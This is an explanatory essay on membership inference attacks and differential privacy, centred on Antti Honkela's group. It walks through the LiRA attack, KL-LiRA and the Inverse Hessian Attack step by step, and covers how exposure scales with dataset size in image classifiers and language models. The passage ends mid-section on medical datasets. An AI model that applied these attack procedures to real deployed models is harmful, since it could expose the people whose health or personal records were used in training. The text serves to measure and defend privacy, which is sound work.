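# Antti Honkela on membership inference and the privacy risks of trained models

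## Honkela's claim, the objection to it, and how membership inference is measured

Antti Honkela is a professor of data science at the University of Helsinki who works on privacy in machine learning. His group measures how much an outsider can learn from a trained model about the people whose records went into it. The usual tool is the membership inference attack, an attempt to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. The group also develops training methods with differential privacy, a proven limit on how much any one record can change the distribution of a training procedure's output. Honkela argues publicly that developers who train on personal data need that kind of proof.

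Honkela became a full professor at the start of 2023, according to his home page, *Antti Honkela*. He coordinates the research programme on privacy-preserving and secure AI at the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI). The University of Helsinki's *Faculty* page lists that role and several positions advising the Finnish government on the privacy of health data. NVIDIA's *Meet the Researcher* lists him as a privacy expert in the steering group of Findata, the authority that grants permits to use Finnish health and social data. That profile is undated but calls him an associate professor, so it predates 2023. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health (STM) also runs an expert group that writes Findata's principles on anonymisation. Honkela attended as an invited expert in November 2022, according to the minutes in STM (2022), and was still attending in spring 2024, according to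 STM (2024).

In January 2023 that group considered whether a particular machine-learning model was anonymous, which Findata needed to know. According to the minutes (STM 2023), the members could not tell from the information they had, but they rated the model high-risk and suggested releasing it only inside a closed computing environment. Honkela has also advised lawmakers. In a statement on a bill about electronic health and social care records, Honkela (2020) told Parliament's Social Affairs and Health Committee that differential privacy could give developers access to training data within EU data protection law. In April 2025 Honkela (2025) commented on the government's draft changes to the law on secondary use of health data.

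### The claim and the objection

In an interview released in June by CSC (2024), Finland's IT centre for science, Honkela and Samuel Kaski of Aalto University discussed their joint project on private training. They said that machine-learning models are prone to memorising their training data, and that if the data include health records, people who later get access to the model may be able to recover them. In the University of Helsinki's undated interview *AI systems process private data*, Honkela gives the example of a chat service where developers could train a model on mental health patients' data to suggest themes and messages to staff. He says such a model must never reveal those data to anyone. He adds that the tendency to memorise is "directly linked" to the dispute over copyright violations in the output of generative AI.

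The claim is broader than the experiments behind it. FCAI's announcement of the group's main result, *How can we ensure anonymity of AI systems?* (2025), began with AI systems in general, which "retain an imprint of their training data". In the study itself, the researchers took a large image classifier already trained on a big dataset and fine-tuned it, or adapted it, to a smaller dataset standing in for the sensitive one. They did not test chatbots or image generators.

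Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, and Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, take the opposing view. They argue that a model worth deploying does not overfit, meaning it does about as well on new records as on its training records, and that a realistic attacker can learn very little from such a model with confidence. In their view, developers who adopt differential privacy may therefore be giving up accuracy for nothing. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) adds that ordinary measures against overfitting, or fine-tuning itself, can give strong protection in practice without reducing accuracy.

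Honkela's group concedes part of this. On its University of Helsinki *Research* page, it writes that differential privacy makes models less useful, which is "not always acceptable", and that the group studies attacks partly to find out when the protection is needed. Both sides therefore accept that the question is how much information leaks and to whom.

### Why membership matters, and what it leaves out

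Membership in a training set can reveal sensitive information, even though the attacker must already hold the record to test it and learns only a yes or a no. Suppose a hospital trains a model only on patients with HIV, to predict how they will respond to a drug. Anyone who can show that a neighbour's blood results were in the training data has learned that the neighbour has HIV, even if no record mentions HIV. Domingo-Ferrer makes this point himself, with a generic disease, and Jebreel and colleagues extend it to addiction treatment programmes and mental health studies. A model trained on everyone who visited the hospital would reveal much less.

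An attacker can also use membership tests to guess an unknown fact about someone, such as a diagnosis. In the method Domingo-Ferrer describes, the attacker takes the target's record, fills in each candidate diagnosis in turn, and tests each version. If only one version looks like a training record, its diagnosis is probably the true one.

His objection is that a match is rarely conclusive. Unless the training data cover a whole population, the matching record may belong to somebody else of the same age, sex and postcode, so the person targeted can plausibly deny having been in the data. This objection has force when the attacker knows only a few common attributes, but much less when the attacker holds a medical image or a long series of laboratory values that nobody else shares. Jebreel and colleagues answer that assuming so much prior knowledge makes the attack contrived. That may be right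 for a curious neighbour, but it is less obviously right for an insurer, an employer's clinic or a relative with access to the file.

Data extraction is a more ambitious attack than membership inference, because the attacker recovers content he did not already have, such as a face or a passage of text. In principle, he could do this by running a membership test on every possible record and keeping those that match. Domingo-Ferrer points out that this quickly becomes infeasible, since a record with 64 bits of information has about 18 billion billion possible versions. Practical extraction attacks avoid this exhaustive search, and he acknowledges that researchers have succeeded with face-recognition models and language models.

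The copyright dispute is about extraction, because it depends on what a generative model outputs. Memorisation may well lie behind both problems, as Honkela says. But a membership test on an image classifier does not measure how often a text generator reproduces a novel, so a reassuring result for the classifier would not show that the generator rarely does so.

### The Likelihood Ratio Attack

Most of the group's measurements use the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues published in 2022. LiRA estimates how a model behaves towards a record when it has trained on that record and when it has not, then tests which pattern the target model (the model under attack) fits better. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard assumptions. The attacker can query the target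 model but cannot see inside it. The attacker also knows what kind of data the model trained on and how much, its architecture, its training algorithm and its hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data).

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, which imitate the target but have training data that he knows. Tobaben and colleagues used 256. He draws the training sets at random so that any given record lands in about half of them, which lets one batch of shadow models serve for attacks on every record.
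2. He feeds the record to each shadow model and notes p, the confidence the model assigns to the correct label. He converts this to log(p / (1 − p)). Raw confidences crowd together just below 1, and the conversion spreads them out: 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. The converted scores also follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, fairly closely.
3. He fits two normal distributions, one to the scores from shadow models that trained on the record and one to the scores from those that did not. The first usually has the higher mean, because training pushes a model to do well on the records it sees.
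4. He feeds the record to the target model, obtains its score t, and divides the height of the first curve at t by the height of the second. That quotient is the likelihood ratio.
5. If the ratio exceeds a threshold of his choosing, he declares the record a member.

Suppose the "in" scores have a mean of 6, the "out" scores have a mean of 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The target model gives the record a score of 6.5. At that score, the "in" curve is about 20 times as high as the "out" curve, so membership explains the score much better than non-membership does.

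If the scores are normally distributed and the attacker has estimated the curves correctly, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other test on the same scores identifies more members at the same false alarm rate. Real scores are only roughly normal, and a stronger attack may exist for real networks.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Two rates describe how well an attack like this works. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of training records that the attack correctly identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of records outside the training data that it wrongly flags. A stricter threshold lowers both rates.

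For simplicity, this example assumes that everyone's record behaves like the invented one. With the threshold at a score of 5, halfway between the two means, the attack has a TPR of 84% and an FPR of 16%. On an even mix of members and outsiders, it is right 84% of the time. But if it is applied to 100,000 people, of whom 10,000 were in the training data, it correctly flags about 8,400 members and wrongly flags about 14,300 outsiders, so a flagged person is more likely than not to be an outsider.

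Move the threshold up to about 7.1 and the FPR drops to 0.1%. The TPR falls to 14%, and the score of 6.5 no longer counts as a hit. But the attack now flags about 1,380 members and only 90 outsiders, and about 94% of its accusations are correct. Jebreel and colleagues express the same arithmetic as a formula for precision, the share of flagged records that are real members:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

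Here p is the share of members among the people the attacker might test. They set p at 10%, as in this example, and call an attack reliable only if its precision is at least 95%, which the invented attack narrowly misses.

Average accuracy also hides people whom an attack exposes completely. An attack that identifies 1% of members with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else has an accuracy of 50.25% on an even mix of members and non-members, barely better than guessing. Yet in a training set of 10,000 patients, it exposes 100 of them. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues, 2025), another study from Honkela's group, reports TPR at a low FPR because confidently identifying even a few people does harm.

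The group often uses attacker advantage, which is TPR minus FPR. Random guessing has an advantage of zero because, on average, it flags members and non-members at the same rate. The advantage means little unless the FPR is fixed beforehand. In the example above, the same attack on the same model has an advantage of 68 percentage points at the loose threshold and about 14 at the strict one.

### Differential privacy as a ceiling

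Differential privacy (DP) limits what any attacker can achieve, whereas a single attack shows only what one attacker managed. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield different models, some more probable than others. A training procedure satisfies DP if, for any two datasets that differ in a single record and any set of possible outcomes, the probability that the outcome falls in that set with one dataset is at most e^epsilon times the probability with the other, plus delta. Smaller values of epsilon and delta give a stronger guarantee.

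The usual way to achieve this in deep learning is DP-SGD. At each training step, it computes the change each record would make to the model on its own, shrinks any change above a set size, and adds random noise to the total. The noise hides any one person's contribution but also makes the model less accurate.

The limit on attacks follows almost directly. Let the outcome be "the attack flags this record". Its probability is the TPR if the record was in the training data and the FPR if it was not, so the TPR can be at most e^epsilon × FPR + delta. Applying the definition to the opposite outcome, "the attack does not flag this record", with the two datasets swapped, gives a second limit. Both must hold, and Pradhan and colleagues state them together:

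TPR ≤ the smaller of e^epsilon × FPR + delta and 1 − e^(−epsilon) × (1 − delta − FPR)

With epsilon = 1, delta = 0.00001 and an FPR of 0.1%, the first expression is 2.718 × 0.001 + 0.00001, or about 0.27%, and the second is about 63%. The smaller value is the limit, so no attacker can identify more than about 0.27% of members at that FPR, however many shadow models he trains, whereas the invented attack on the unprotected model identified 14%. If 10% of the people he tests against the protected model are members, at most about 23% of those he flags will be members.

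The protection depends heavily on epsilon. At epsilon = 8, with everything else unchanged, the proof no longer rules out an attack with a TPR above 99.9%, though such an attack may not exist.

Attacks therefore give a lower bound on leakage, and DP gives an upper bound. If an attack reaches a TPR of 5% at an FPR of 0.1%, the model leaks at least that much, and a better attack might find more. Solving the formula for epsilon with the same delta gives a value of at least 3.9, so a developer who had promised epsilon = 1 must have made a mistake. Researchers use attacks this way to check privacy claims.

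The two bounds also assume different attackers. DP guards against someone who knows every training record except the one being tested. The LiRA attacker knows only what kind of data the model was trained on, and Tobaben and colleagues note that uncertainty about the other records probably gives some protection. When an attack falls far short of the DP limit, a better attack may close part of the gap, but the rest may close only for an attacker who already has most of the data.

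## How the risk falls as the number of examples per class grows

A model that learns from more records should depend less on any one of them. Tobaben and colleagues measured how quickly that dependence fades when developers fine-tune an image classifier, in a study first posted in February 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. At a fixed false positive rate, attacker advantage follows a power law in S, the number of training examples per class, so each tenfold increase in S divides the advantage by roughly the same factor. That factor is about three for most records but less than two for the most exposed record. Honkela relies largely on this difference in his public argument.

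### Why the advantage shrinks as 1/√S

The researchers first derived the law for a classifier simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each class has a true centre, and its records are normally distributed around that centre. Training averages S records from each class. To classify a new record, the model computes its inner product with each class average, which is larger when the two point in similar directions, and picks the class with the largest value. Their real experiments used a similar setup. They left the pre-trained network unchanged and trained only a new final layer, which scores an image's features against one set of weights per class.

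The attacker uses the record's score against its own class average. Call the record x, the true centre of its class m, and the covariance of the class (how widely, and in which directions, its records scatter) Σ. If x was in the training data, it makes up 1/S of the average and pulls the average slightly towards itself. That raises the expected score by

gap = ⟨x, x − m⟩ / S

The other records in the class are a random draw, so the score also varies from one training set to the next. Its standard deviation is

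noise = √(xᵀΣx) / √S

Both shrink as S grows, but the gap shrinks faster. Their ratio, r, is therefore proportional to 1/√S. The best possible attack on this classifier has

TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + r)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When r is small, TPR − FPR is close to r times a constant that depends only on the FPR, so the advantage also falls as 1/√S. On a plot with logarithmic axes, that is a straight line with a slope of −0.5.

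Suppose a hypothetical record has r = 10/√S and the attacker accepts an FPR of 10%. With 100 examples per class, the gap equals one standard deviation and the attacker's advantage is 29 percentage points. The advantage falls to 1.9 points with 10,000 examples per class and 0.18 with a million. The second hundredfold increase cuts the advantage by a factor of about ten, but the first cuts it by more because the law only holds when S is large.

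The theorem applies to a single fixed record. It assumes infinitely many shadow models and an attacker who can draw records from the same population as the training data, though the researchers show that an approximation of that population is enough if the attacker's estimates are close enough. The number of classes makes no difference. The law also holds for the average record, and for the worst case as long as no record lies arbitrarily far from the centre of its class. If this held for real networks, collecting more data would protect everyone at the same rate, without differential privacy.

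### What the experiments found

Tobaben and colleagues tested the law on two networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labelled photographs: ViT-B, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, and ResNet-50, an older design with 24 million. They fine-tuned each on six public datasets of everyday objects, pets, satellite images and tissue samples, keeping only datasets on which the model reached at least 80% accuracy, because nobody would deploy a less accurate one. They attacked the fine-tuned models with LiRA and with the Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA), which compares the record under attack with other randomly chosen records and works better than LiRA when there are few shadow models.

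The risk fell steeply as the number of examples per class (S) grew. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, LiRA identified 46% of the members at an FPR of 0.1% when ViT-B was trained on eight examples per class, and 1.3% when it was trained on 2,048. The model trained on eight examples per class classified 92.7% of new images correctly, so good accuracy on new data does not by itself mean that a model is safe to release. On Patch Camelyon, a two-class set of lymph-node tissue images, the TPR at the same FPR fell from 3.2% with 256 examples per class to 0.2% with 65,536. RMIA showed the same pattern at an FPR of 10% but gave noisier results at lower FPRs.

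The researchers then fitted a regression to the ViT-B results:

log(TPR − FPR) = β_S log S + β_C log C + β_0

Here C is the number of classes. R² measures the fit as the share of the variation in the results that the formula accounts for. They also checked how well the formula, fitted on ViT-B alone, matched the results for ResNet-50.

| FPR | Slope for S | Slope for C | R² on ViT-B | R² on ResNet-50 |
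|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.506 | +0.090 | 0.952 | 0.907 |
| 1% | −0.555 | +0.182 | 0.946 | 0.854 |
| 0.1% | −0.627 | +0.300 | 0.930 | 0.790 |

At an FPR of 10%, the slope for S matches the theory almost exactly. At 0.1%, the advantage falls faster than the theory implies, dropping to about a quarter when there are ten times as many examples per class. This faster fall benefits the average person in the data.

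More classes raise the risk, although the simplified model has no such effect. Ten times as many classes double the advantage at an FPR of 0.1%, but this trend is weaker and less regular than the one for examples per class. The regression also separates the two effects poorly, because its only two-class dataset is also the only one with more than 2,048 examples per class. In a cleaner experiment, the researchers kept 32 examples per class and varied how many classes they used from each dataset. On CIFAR-100, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% rose from 3.5% with two classes to 21% with 64, even though the larger training set had 32 times as many images. But on a satellite dataset, the TPR fell when the number of classes went from eight to sixteen.

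So the total size of a dataset is a bad guide to its safety. A hospital may hold a million records but have only 200 patients with a rare disease. In the simplified model, those patients are as exposed as they would be in a small dataset, because each record affects only the average of its own class. The experiments used equal numbers of examples in every class, so they did not test this case directly, but Tobaben and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found smaller classes more vulnerable.

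### The most exposed record

All the figures so far are averages over records. To measure the risk to individual records, the researchers trained 257 models on Patch Camelyon, attacked each one using the others, and computed each image's TPR at an FPR of 10%. They then tracked several high quantiles of these TPRs, along with the TPR of the most exposed record. Only the most exposed 1% of records exceed the 99% quantile, for example.

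The quantiles were consistent with the theory, with slopes between −0.48 and −0.57. The maximum fell much more slowly, with a slope of −0.27. To cut the advantage to a tenth, a developer needs 100 times as much data at a slope of −0.5 (10^(1/0.5)), but about 5,000 times as much at −0.27 (10^(1/0.27)).

With 65,536 examples per class, the average TPR was 10.5%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The paper lists 49% as the TPR for the most exposed record, but this figure is probably the advantage, since some high quantiles in the same list would otherwise be below the false positive rate. Either way, the attacker does far better against this one person than on average.

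The maximum falls slowly even though the theorem covers every record. One likely reason is that the advantage cannot exceed 90 points at an FPR of 10%, and a record that the attacker identifies nearly every time stays close to that ceiling for a while as S grows. Its decline should then steepen, and it did, with the maximum having a slope of −0.35 for S of 32,768 and above. The way the maximum is measured may also contribute. Each record appears in only about 128 of the 257 models, so its TPR is a noisy estimate, and a larger dataset has more records that could produce an extreme value.

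### How much data would match a DP guarantee

Tobaben and colleagues compared these results with the DP limits on TPR, with delta at 0.00001. They used the fitted formulas to find the number of examples per class, S, at which LiRA's expected TPR against an unprotected two-class model drops to the DP limit.

| Epsilon | Average, FPR 10% | Average, FPR 1% | Average, FPR 0.1% | Most exposed record, FPR 10% |
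|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5,400 | 69,000 | 320,000 | 5.5 billion |
| 0.50 | 1,100 | 16,000 | 88,000 | 260 million |
| 0.75 | 360 | 5,900 | 38,000 | 35 million |
| 1.00 | 160 | 2,700 | 19,000 | 7.0 million |

At epsilon = 1 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 10%, the average record needs 160 examples per class, while the most exposed record needs about 7 million. At an FPR of 0.1%, the average record needs about 19,000.

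All of these numbers come from fitted lines rather than direct measurement, but 19,000 is more trustworthy than seven million because it lies within the range of S that the researchers tested, though only on Patch Camelyon. Seven million is extrapolated from one dataset to more than 100 times the largest S they tried, and it assumes a slope of −0.27, although the slope was already getting steeper at the top of the range. If the advantage against the most exposed record is 49 points at S = 65,536 and the slope stays at −0.35, reaching the DP limit of 17 would take about 1.3 million examples per class. It would take about 530,000 if the slope reached the theoretical −0.5 straight away.

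FCAI said in its announcement that effectively eliminating the vulnerability "would require impractically large datasets". This holds even under the lower estimates, since few hospitals have half a million images of each diagnosis. But it applies to the most exposed people. The estimate for the average record is 19,000 examples per class, which is a lot for a rare disease but quite ordinary for a common one.

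The researchers also warn against treating the epsilons in the table as equivalent to those of real DP training. An unprotected model that matches the limit for epsilon = 1 leaks the most that guarantee would allow, as measured at one false positive rate and against one attack. A model trained with epsilon = 1 would normally leak far less. The table therefore makes training on large datasets look more private than it is, and Honkela takes the result as a reason to use DP.

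### Models trained from scratch, and awkward data

The formula still fit well when the researchers changed the fine-tuning method and trained small adjustment layers throughout ResNet-50 as well as a new final layer. It failed for models trained from scratch, where every parameter is learned from the sensitive data.

There is little evidence on how the vulnerability of fine-tuned models compares with that of models trained from scratch. Tobaben and colleagues knew of only two published LiRA results for image classifiers trained from scratch, both from the 2022 paper that introduced the attack. For CIFAR-10, with 2,500 examples per class, the regression predicts a TPR of about 1.1% at an FPR of 0.1%, but the measured TPR was 8.4%. For CIFAR-100, with 250 per class, it predicts about 8.5%, but the measured TPR was 27.6%. The earlier attack was also stronger, because it queried the model with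 several altered versions of each image, so training from scratch may not explain the whole difference. FCAI stated without qualification that fine-tuned models are less vulnerable. That is probably right, and Tobaben and colleagues cite earlier work by Feldman and Zhang that found much less memorisation in fine-tuned networks, but two results are too few to show how large the difference is.

The risk may not follow a power law at all for large networks trained from scratch. The derivation requires the gap between "in" and "out" scores to vanish relative to the noise as S grows. This happens in the simplified classifier because each record has an equal share in an average. But a large network can memorise an unusual record, and then the gap may not close however many ordinary records are added.

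The theory also assumes that records far from the centre of their class are extremely rare. The researchers leave heavy-tailed distributions, where extreme records are more common, to future work. This omission is important for health data, because unusual patients often have the most to lose. The law also assumes that the attacker does not know the other training records, and it can fail if the attacker knows some of them.

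### Language models

Generative models have no classes and usually train on far more data than classifiers. The closest test of how dataset size affects them is *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, by Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025). They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-type models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text and attacked them with LiRA. They report AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

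Under normal conditions, with one pass over an amount of text suited to the model's size, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the billion-parameter model it was 0.553. When the researchers varied the size of the dataset for a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million text samples and was below 0.7 for both very small and very large datasets, so it did not follow a power law. The risk was plausibly low for very small datasets because a model that makes a single pass over very little text has barely trained. Tobaben and colleagues, by contrast, tuned the number of passes to suit each dataset, and allowed up to 200. Repetition also increased the risk in the language models, where the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes.

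Hayes and colleagues also trained one model 127 times on the same data, changing only the order of the samples. The AUC barely changed, but the attack's decisions about individual samples varied between runs. At an FPR of 2%, the decisions on about 18% of the members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. Correctly identifying these samples as members depends more on chance in the training run than on any reliable trace of the text. This supports the sceptics' view that an attacker can rarely be sure, at least for language models that have seen each text once.

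A second study supports the same conclusion for the average record. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. In their example, a model of that size is trained on 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much. They conclude that most modern language models train on too much data for reliable membership inference on the average record. A model may still have memorised a few texts completely.

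The results also complicate Honkela's link between memorisation and copyright. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 samples that LiRA flagged most strongly in one model and checked whether the model would continue each text word for word. They found no correlation between a sample's membership score and whether the model reproduced it, although the model was small and had made only one pass over its training data, so there was little to extract.

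In Honkela's example of a chat service, a developer would more likely fine-tune an existing language model on patients' conversations than pre-train a new one, and the dataset would be much smaller. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tested fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The best attack had an AUC of 0.870 with 10,000 training records and 0.724 with 250,000. If the advantage had shrunk with the square root of the dataset size, as in the simplified classifier, the AUC would have dropped to about 0.59. This result covers only one model and one dataset, but it suggests that fine-tuned language models may need even more data than image classifiers to be equally safe.

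## How model settings and the attacker's knowledge change the measured risk

The LiRA attacker in Tobaben and colleagues' experiments knew the target model's architecture and hyperparameters. Developers can keep both secret, so those results might overstate what an outsider can do. Pradhan and colleagues found that hiding the hyperparameters gave almost no protection, but hiding the architecture helped a lot.

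### Keeping the settings secret

They fine-tuned ViT-B and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 50 or 100 examples per class. The attacker had data of the same kind as the training data but didn't know the hyperparameters. When he tuned each shadow model for accuracy, assuming the developer had done the same, the attack reached only 25% of the TPR of an attacker who knew the settings, at an FPR of 0.1%. LiRA relies on a model's confidence about a particular image, which can differ between equally accurate models.

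The group's alternative, KL-LiRA, uses the target model as a guide.

1. The attacker tunes models on a few of his own datasets, which gives him a list of candidate settings.
2. He trains at least one shadow model with each candidate.
3. He feeds the same records to the target model and to each shadow model, and measures how far apart the two distributions of scores are. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the attack its name.
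4. He keeps the candidate with the closest match and trains all his shadow models with it.

At an FPR of 0.1%, KL-LiRA's average TPR was nearly equal to that of the attacker who knew the settings. KL-LiRA needs more compute, but not a prohibitive amount. Sixteen candidates with one model each were enough. With 20 tuning trials per candidate, that means training 447 models instead of 128, by the group's formula. Tuning every shadow model for accuracy would mean training 2,560.

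When the attacker built shadow models on a different architecture from the target's, the TPR of both attacks at an FPR of 0.1% fell by nearly 93%, although KL-LiRA still did 75% better than tuning for accuracy. That drop reflects a single wrong guess about the architecture. Developers who fine-tune usually start from a well-known public model, so an attacker could perhaps try several and keep the one whose scores fit best. A developer who describes the model in a journal article reveals the architecture anyway.

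### An attacker who knows more

*Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (Bai, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) compared LiRA with six other attacks on fine-tuned image classifiers. LiRA was the strongest in most settings. On CIFAR-10 with 128 examples per class, it identified 12% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, while no other attack identified more than 4%. Using more than 64 shadow models improved LiRA little. Querying the target model with flipped or shifted copies of an image also barely helped when developers had trained only the final layer, though it does help against models trained from scratch.

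The researchers concluded that it makes little difference to the strongest attacks whether developers train only the final layer, add small adjustment layers or retrain the whole network, but their results for very small datasets don't fit that conclusion well. For ResNet-50 with 16 examples per class, LiRA's median TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 51% for the final layer alone, 73% with adjustment layers and 98% for the whole network. Each figure comes from only five target models, but a developer with so little data should not assume that the choice has no effect on the risk.

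The Inverse Hessian Attack, which Suri and colleagues published in 2024, behaved differently from the other attacks. Its attacker can read the model's parameters and has every training record except the one in question. Each training record pulls the parameters in some direction, and by the end of training these pulls roughly cancel out. The attacker adds up the pulls of the records he has and checks whether the remaining record's pull would cancel the total. He uses the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the final parameters, to work out how far a given pull would have moved the model.

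On Patch Camelyon, LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 1% fell from 10% with 256 examples per class to 1% with 65,536, which is no better than guessing. The Inverse Hessian Attack's median TPR was 3% with 256 examples per class, 1% with 1,024, 5% with 16,384 and 4% with 65,536. The safer conclusion is that this attack did not weaken as the data grew. Bai and colleagues describe a substantial increase, but the spread between runs was about as large as the medians.

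The power law depends on the attacker not knowing which other records the developer used, because that uncertainty produces the random variation that hides a record. In the simplified classifier, an attacker who knows the other records can subtract them from the class average and see whether the last record is there, regardless of how many records there are. Real training adds its own randomness, but the power law does not describe how well that randomness hides a record.

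Few outsiders have all of a hospital's training data except one patient's. A staff member might, and so might someone attacking a model trained on a public dataset plus a few private records.

### The sceptics' case

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer argue that the usual tests overstate the strength of even the ordinary attacker. They gave the attacker 256 shadow models and a good idea of how the developer trained the target model, but made the rest of the test more realistic.

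The researchers first examined overfitting. The original LiRA tests used models that were much more confident on their training images than on new ones. When the researchers trained a CIFAR-10 model in the same way, its average loss was 71 times as high on new images as on training images, even though it classified 93.6% of the new images correctly. They then trained a second model with more varied image alterations, a stronger penalty on large weights, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. For a third, they applied similar measures while fine-tuning a pre-trained network. The loss ratio was 1.9 for the second model and 1.4 for the third.

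The table gives results for an attacker who aims for an FPR of 0.1%, including precision for three proportions of members among the people tested.

| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy on new images | TPR | Precision, 50% members | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, original method | 93.6% | 10.2% | 99% | 92% | 51% |
| From scratch, measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.8% | 95% | 73% | 22% |
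| Fine-tuned, measures against overfitting | 97.0% | 0.56% | 84% | 37% | 5% |

Without fine-tuning, the same kind of protective measures lowered accuracy by about one point on CIFAR-100 and nearly two on a dataset of shopping records. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on all three image datasets.

These figures also reflect a change in how the attacker sets his threshold. Most evaluators choose it from the target model's scores on records whose membership they already know, which no real attacker can do. Here he takes the median of the thresholds that would have worked on his shadow models. Against the overfitted model, this gives him almost exactly the FPR he wants. Against the second model, when he aims for 0.001%, he gets 0.033% on average, 33 times his target.

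Most of that error disappears if the attacker uses a variant of LiRA that estimates one spread of scores for all records instead of a separate spread for each. Its FPR averaged 0.002%. At the looser threshold, it identified 0.83% of the fine-tuned model's members instead of 0.56%. A sensible attacker would choose this variant, so the table understates the risk somewhat.

Precision falls from left to right because members make up a smaller share of the people tested. Suppose an attack has a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 0.1%, and the attacker tests 100,000 people. If half of them are members, the attacker correctly flags 5,000 members and wrongly flags 50 non-members, so about 99% of positive results are right. If only 1% are members, the attacker flags 100 members and 99 non-members, so only about 50% are right.

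Jebreel and colleagues write that an attack threatens privacy if it significantly shifts the attacker's prior belief. An attack that raises the chance of being right about each person it flags from 1% to 50% surely does so, even though it doesn't prove that any particular person was in the training data. Their requirement of 95% precision makes sense for an accusation in court, but an insurer deciding whom to investigate could manage with much less. The LiRA study acknowledges that an attack with moderate precision can still supply targets for further investigation.

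The four researchers also retrained the CIFAR-10 model that used measures against overfitting, along with its shadow models, 12 times, changing only the random seed. At a target FPR of 0.001%, LiRA flagged 4,833 training images in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. The rankings were more stable, with any two runs sharing on average 330 of their 500 most exposed images. Most images that dropped off the list stayed close to the cut-off.

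A developer therefore cannot run one test, delete the flagged records and consider everyone else safe. The developer releases one particular model, and the people it exposes are not protected just because another run would have exposed somebody else. The researchers accept that a fixed model can still put people at risk.

The two sides nearly agree on the size of the average risk. The sceptics' best attack on a fine-tuned CIFAR-10 model had a TPR of 0.83%, close to the 1.1% that Tobaben and colleagues' formula predicts for the same amount of data.

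In Jebreel and colleagues' wider survey, only 16 of 61 combinations of attack and dataset reached 95% precision when 10% of candidates were members. Of the 37 combinations with enough published detail to check, 27 used target models whose accuracy was more than ten points higher on training data than on new data. No attack met all the survey's conditions for a real threat, which also include a competitive target model and a reasonable cost.

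The complaint about overfitted targets is fair. The condition on computation is harder to defend, because it classes any attack that needs two or more extra models as computationally demanding. In the LiRA study, training 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 from scratch took about 29 hours, which would not deter a company with a financial motive.

### Errors in the usual measurements

Honkela's group found that two common shortcuts exaggerate the risk (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026, *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*).

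The first arises because evaluators draw all their training sets from one limited pool of records. If each set takes half the pool, the sets overlap heavily, and the models differ less from one another than models trained on fresh data would. The variance of the scores shrinks roughly in line with

measured variance ≈ true variance × (1 − N / N₊)

where N is the size of each training set and N₊ the size of the pool. With half the pool, the measured variance is half the true one, so the "in" and "out" curves look too narrow and too easy to tell apart. Dividing by the factor in brackets corrected this on Patch Camelyon. On a dataset of census records, it tended to correct too much, because some of the variation comes from the training process and does not depend on the pool. The researchers therefore also offer a slower method that estimates the two parts separately.

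Tobaben and colleagues also drew half the pool, so their risk figures are probably too high. In the simplified classifier, the correction would leave the slope of the power law unchanged but halve the data needed to match a given DP limit. The correction does not apply to an attacker who knows, for example, which 1,000 patients a hospital picked its 500 from, because that attacker faces less variation.

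The other shortcut is to pool the scores of all records and apply a single threshold. An overall FPR of 1% can then be an average of much higher rates for some records and much lower rates for others, and the pooled TPR was higher than the true average. Rescaling each record's scores by the mean and spread of its own "out" scores largely removed the error. With this fix, 64 shadow models gave nearly the same result as a reference calculation with 4,096.

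These corrections lower the average, which supports the sceptics' view. But Jälkö and colleagues warn against relying on averages at all. They cite a 2024 study by Aerni and colleagues in which the average TPR was 4% at an FPR of 0.1%, but the TPR for a single record reached 99.9%.

### Patients whom the average hides

In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) looked for such people in seven medical datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients and calculated an AUC for every record. Each patient's score was the highest AUC among their records, since identifying one record is enough. The team took measures against overfitting, and the models came within a few percentage points of published diagnostic performance.

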